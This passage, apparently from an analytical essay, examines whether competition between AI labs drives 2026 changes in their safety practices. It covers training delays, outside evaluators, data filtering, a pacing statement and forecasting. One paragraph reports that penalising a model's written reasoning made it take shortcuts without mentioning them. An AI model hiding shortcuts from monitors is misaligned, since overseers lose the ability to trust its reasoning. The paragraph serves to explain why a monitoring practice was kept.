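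Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished training one set of models and would use its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham, given how publicly Amodei had committed himself. The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss, since those people can't work on the next model's abilities while they work on its safety.

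Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, according to *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters (Parekh, 2026). The rise is only weak evidence against the view that markets punish caution, because the stock was already volatile. It had fallen below its $83 offer price the week before, then gained about 10% from that low before the announcement. The announcement also didn't affect the models that Anthropic already sells.

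Anthropic was also unusually rich at the time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier, in the largest share offering on record. Determinists expect costly safety methods to survive where a lab has slack, and few companies have ever had more slack than Anthropic had then.

### Outside evaluators, readable reasoning and a weaker hacker

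In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other groups in November. Its evaluators work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements don't cost either company much money or use much computing power. Each company gives up some secrecy, and some control over what the public learns if it skimps on safety.

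In its October 2026 account of how it developed Gemini 4 Argon, Google gives an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In one training run, engineers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives up an easy way to make the reasoning look better by not penalising it. But the practice also helps its engineers find faults, so Google might keep it even if it cared only about the product.

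The Chinese lab Moonshot accepted a loss of capability when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Anyone can download the model and run it without Moonshot's supervision, so a filter on the company's own servers would not have covered those copies. The loss was bearable because the previous model had scored only 33% and most customers don't buy a model for its hacking skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the downloadable models on a widely used index in early December, though the best American models were better.

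### Insiders ask for a common brake

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later rose to 1,386. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

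Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to survive it. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had opposed the idea two days earlier.

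People outside the American labs make the same argument. A report summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that a lab that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. It recommends a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries stop together and can check on one another.

All this is good evidence that people inside the labs feel the pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure leaves them no choice. The statement calls for a government to act, not for any employer to act alone. A lab that wanted to look responsible could endorse it without slowing down, and a lab that feared being overtaken would welcome a rule that also bound its rivals. Some observers credited the statement with that summer's training pauses. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to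 pause, and Anthropic likewise pointed to its own incidents.

### Did competition cause the changes?

A lab can blame its rivals when it weakens a safeguard for other reasons, or cite efficiency when it shortens a test because of its rivals. Each stated reason therefore needs checking against the most plausible alternative explanation.

| Change | Main cost of the practice | Lab's stated reason | Best rival explanation |
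|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety team doesn't get its computing power (2023–24) | Computing power | It would spread the work across other teams | Products needed the chips |
| OpenAI shortens tests (reported 2025) | Time before release | Automation | Pressure to release first |
| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals (2025) | None until used | A careless rival would change the risks | A wish for more freedom |
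| Google publishes a model card late (2025) | Staff time | The release was experimental | Hurry to release |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (2026) | Possible long delays | Careful labs would fall behind | Unclear thresholds and poor tests |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause training (2026) | Development time | Incidents with agents | Fear of lawsuits and regulation |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators (2026) | Secrecy and control | Independent checks | Expected legal requirements |
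| Google leaves written reasoning alone (2026) | An easy way to improve appearances | Penalties teach models to hide shortcuts | It helps engineers find faults |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack material (2026) | Capability | Less misuse | Fear of foreign restrictions |
| Anthropic delays training and holds back releases (2026) | Development time and sales | A higher standard of safety | Politics, or a natural gap in training |
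| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research (2026) | Slower research | A first step towards a speed limit | Support for a law that would bind rivals |

Anthropic's dropped promise is the best case for separating the explanations, because the company gave several reasons. Besides competition, it blamed unclear thresholds. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that no company could provide some of the safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently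 not possible".

These reasons would have led to different policies. A company troubled only by poor tests could have dropped its fixed thresholds and still promised to stop whenever it couldn't show that a model was safe. Poor tests explain well why Anthropic replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a demand for good arguments, but not why it made its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. A monopolist with the same poor tests would have had no competitors to write into its policy. The impossibility of meeting the highest security standard doesn't explain this condition either, since Anthropic could have removed that one standard and kept the rest.

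Politics is harder to separate from competition. Regulation would help Anthropic largely by binding its rivals, so the lack of regulation matters mostly because Anthropic has rivals. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The timing partly supports the other reasons. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, told critics that many staff could see early discussion of a policy like the new one in January 2025, thirteen months before the company adopted it, so a rival's move in early 2026 can't have been the original cause. Anthropic may have been responding to pressure it expected, which Dafoe calls vicarious selection, or it may have been unhappy with its thresholds from the start. Thomas thinks setting exact triggers years in advance was a poor way for careful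 developers to make safety policy. Competition probably explains why the promises now depend on what rivals do, and immature testing explains much of why they are vaguer.

Competition might also lead labs to add safeguards, as Amodei's race to the top requires. Nolan thought the two companies that paused in the summer seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers. Anthropic and OpenAI also let in outside evaluators within about a month of each other. But serious incidents had just embarrassed both companies, and Amodei notes that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. Both labs may have been responding to these events, so their similar behaviour doesn't show that one was copying the other.

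The November delay has a political explanation too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. A company that expects a law has reason to show restraint and offer its own practice as a model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also upset many of its former allies and that the delay came amid mounting criticism from people who work on AI safety. These pressures don't make the delay insincere, but without them the same company, with the same rivals, might not have delayed.

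### What comparisons could show

Comparing labs that face the same rivals but differ in wealth would be useful. Google DeepMind belongs to a company with large advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on investors. If competition drives cuts to safety, Anthropic and OpenAI should cut more than Google does when the gap between the leading labs narrows. Google was late to publish a model card in 2025, which shows that wealth doesn't guarantee timely documentation, but testing the prediction would require comparing the labs' safety tests.

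Researchers could also follow one lab when something outside its control changes its competitive position. In June 2026, by Parekh's account, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. A researcher could check whether Anthropic shortened its tests or weakened its filters to make up the lost time. Its policy revision of July 8 removed no safeguard, although it narrowed the definition of dangerous progress in automated research. That is mildly reassuring, but engineers can quietly skip part of a test without any change to the policy. Anthropic also may not have fallen far behind, since the government restricted OpenAI too.

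Secrecy biases any count made from public announcements, because labs publicise delays and have reason to keep quiet about shortcuts. OpenAI's shorter tests became known only because people spoke to a newspaper, whereas Amodei wrote more than 4,000 words about Anthropic's restraint. The table above lists more additions than cuts in 2026, but that could be true even if most unannounced changes were cuts. Evaluators with access to a lab's internal records could correct some of the bias if they publish their findings every year.

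Some people have begun to track systematically whether AI companies keep their promises. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, since a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets no credit. They also don't show why a company fell short. Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures, but the review won't cover whether those procedures make its models safer.

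Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can recall only one AI company leader who kept an expensive promise about safety. That was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google because Google agreed to an ethics board. Yudkowsky is a committed critic working from memory, and quiet compliance is easy to forget. Nobody knows how many kept promises his list leaves out, and lists of technologies people gave up have the same weakness.

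Published forecasts would be a fairer test, because the forecaster can't choose the cases afterwards. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause, and Habryka then set up a prediction market on whether they ever would. By April 2026 the market's probability was about zero. Anthropic paused some training that summer, but in response to incidents, not because its policy compelled it to. Those who doubted that the commitments would force a pause were right, but they would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic would never pause.

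Few forecasts cover particular practices, though Anthropic's November announcements would suit them well. A forecaster could predict now whether pretraining will begin in January, and whether the company will keep the 14-day wait for each of its next three frontier models. The most informative case would be a wait during which a rival released a better model. If Anthropic still waited the full 14 days, a sceptic would find it harder to argue that the wait had survived only because no rival was close enough to take advantage of it.
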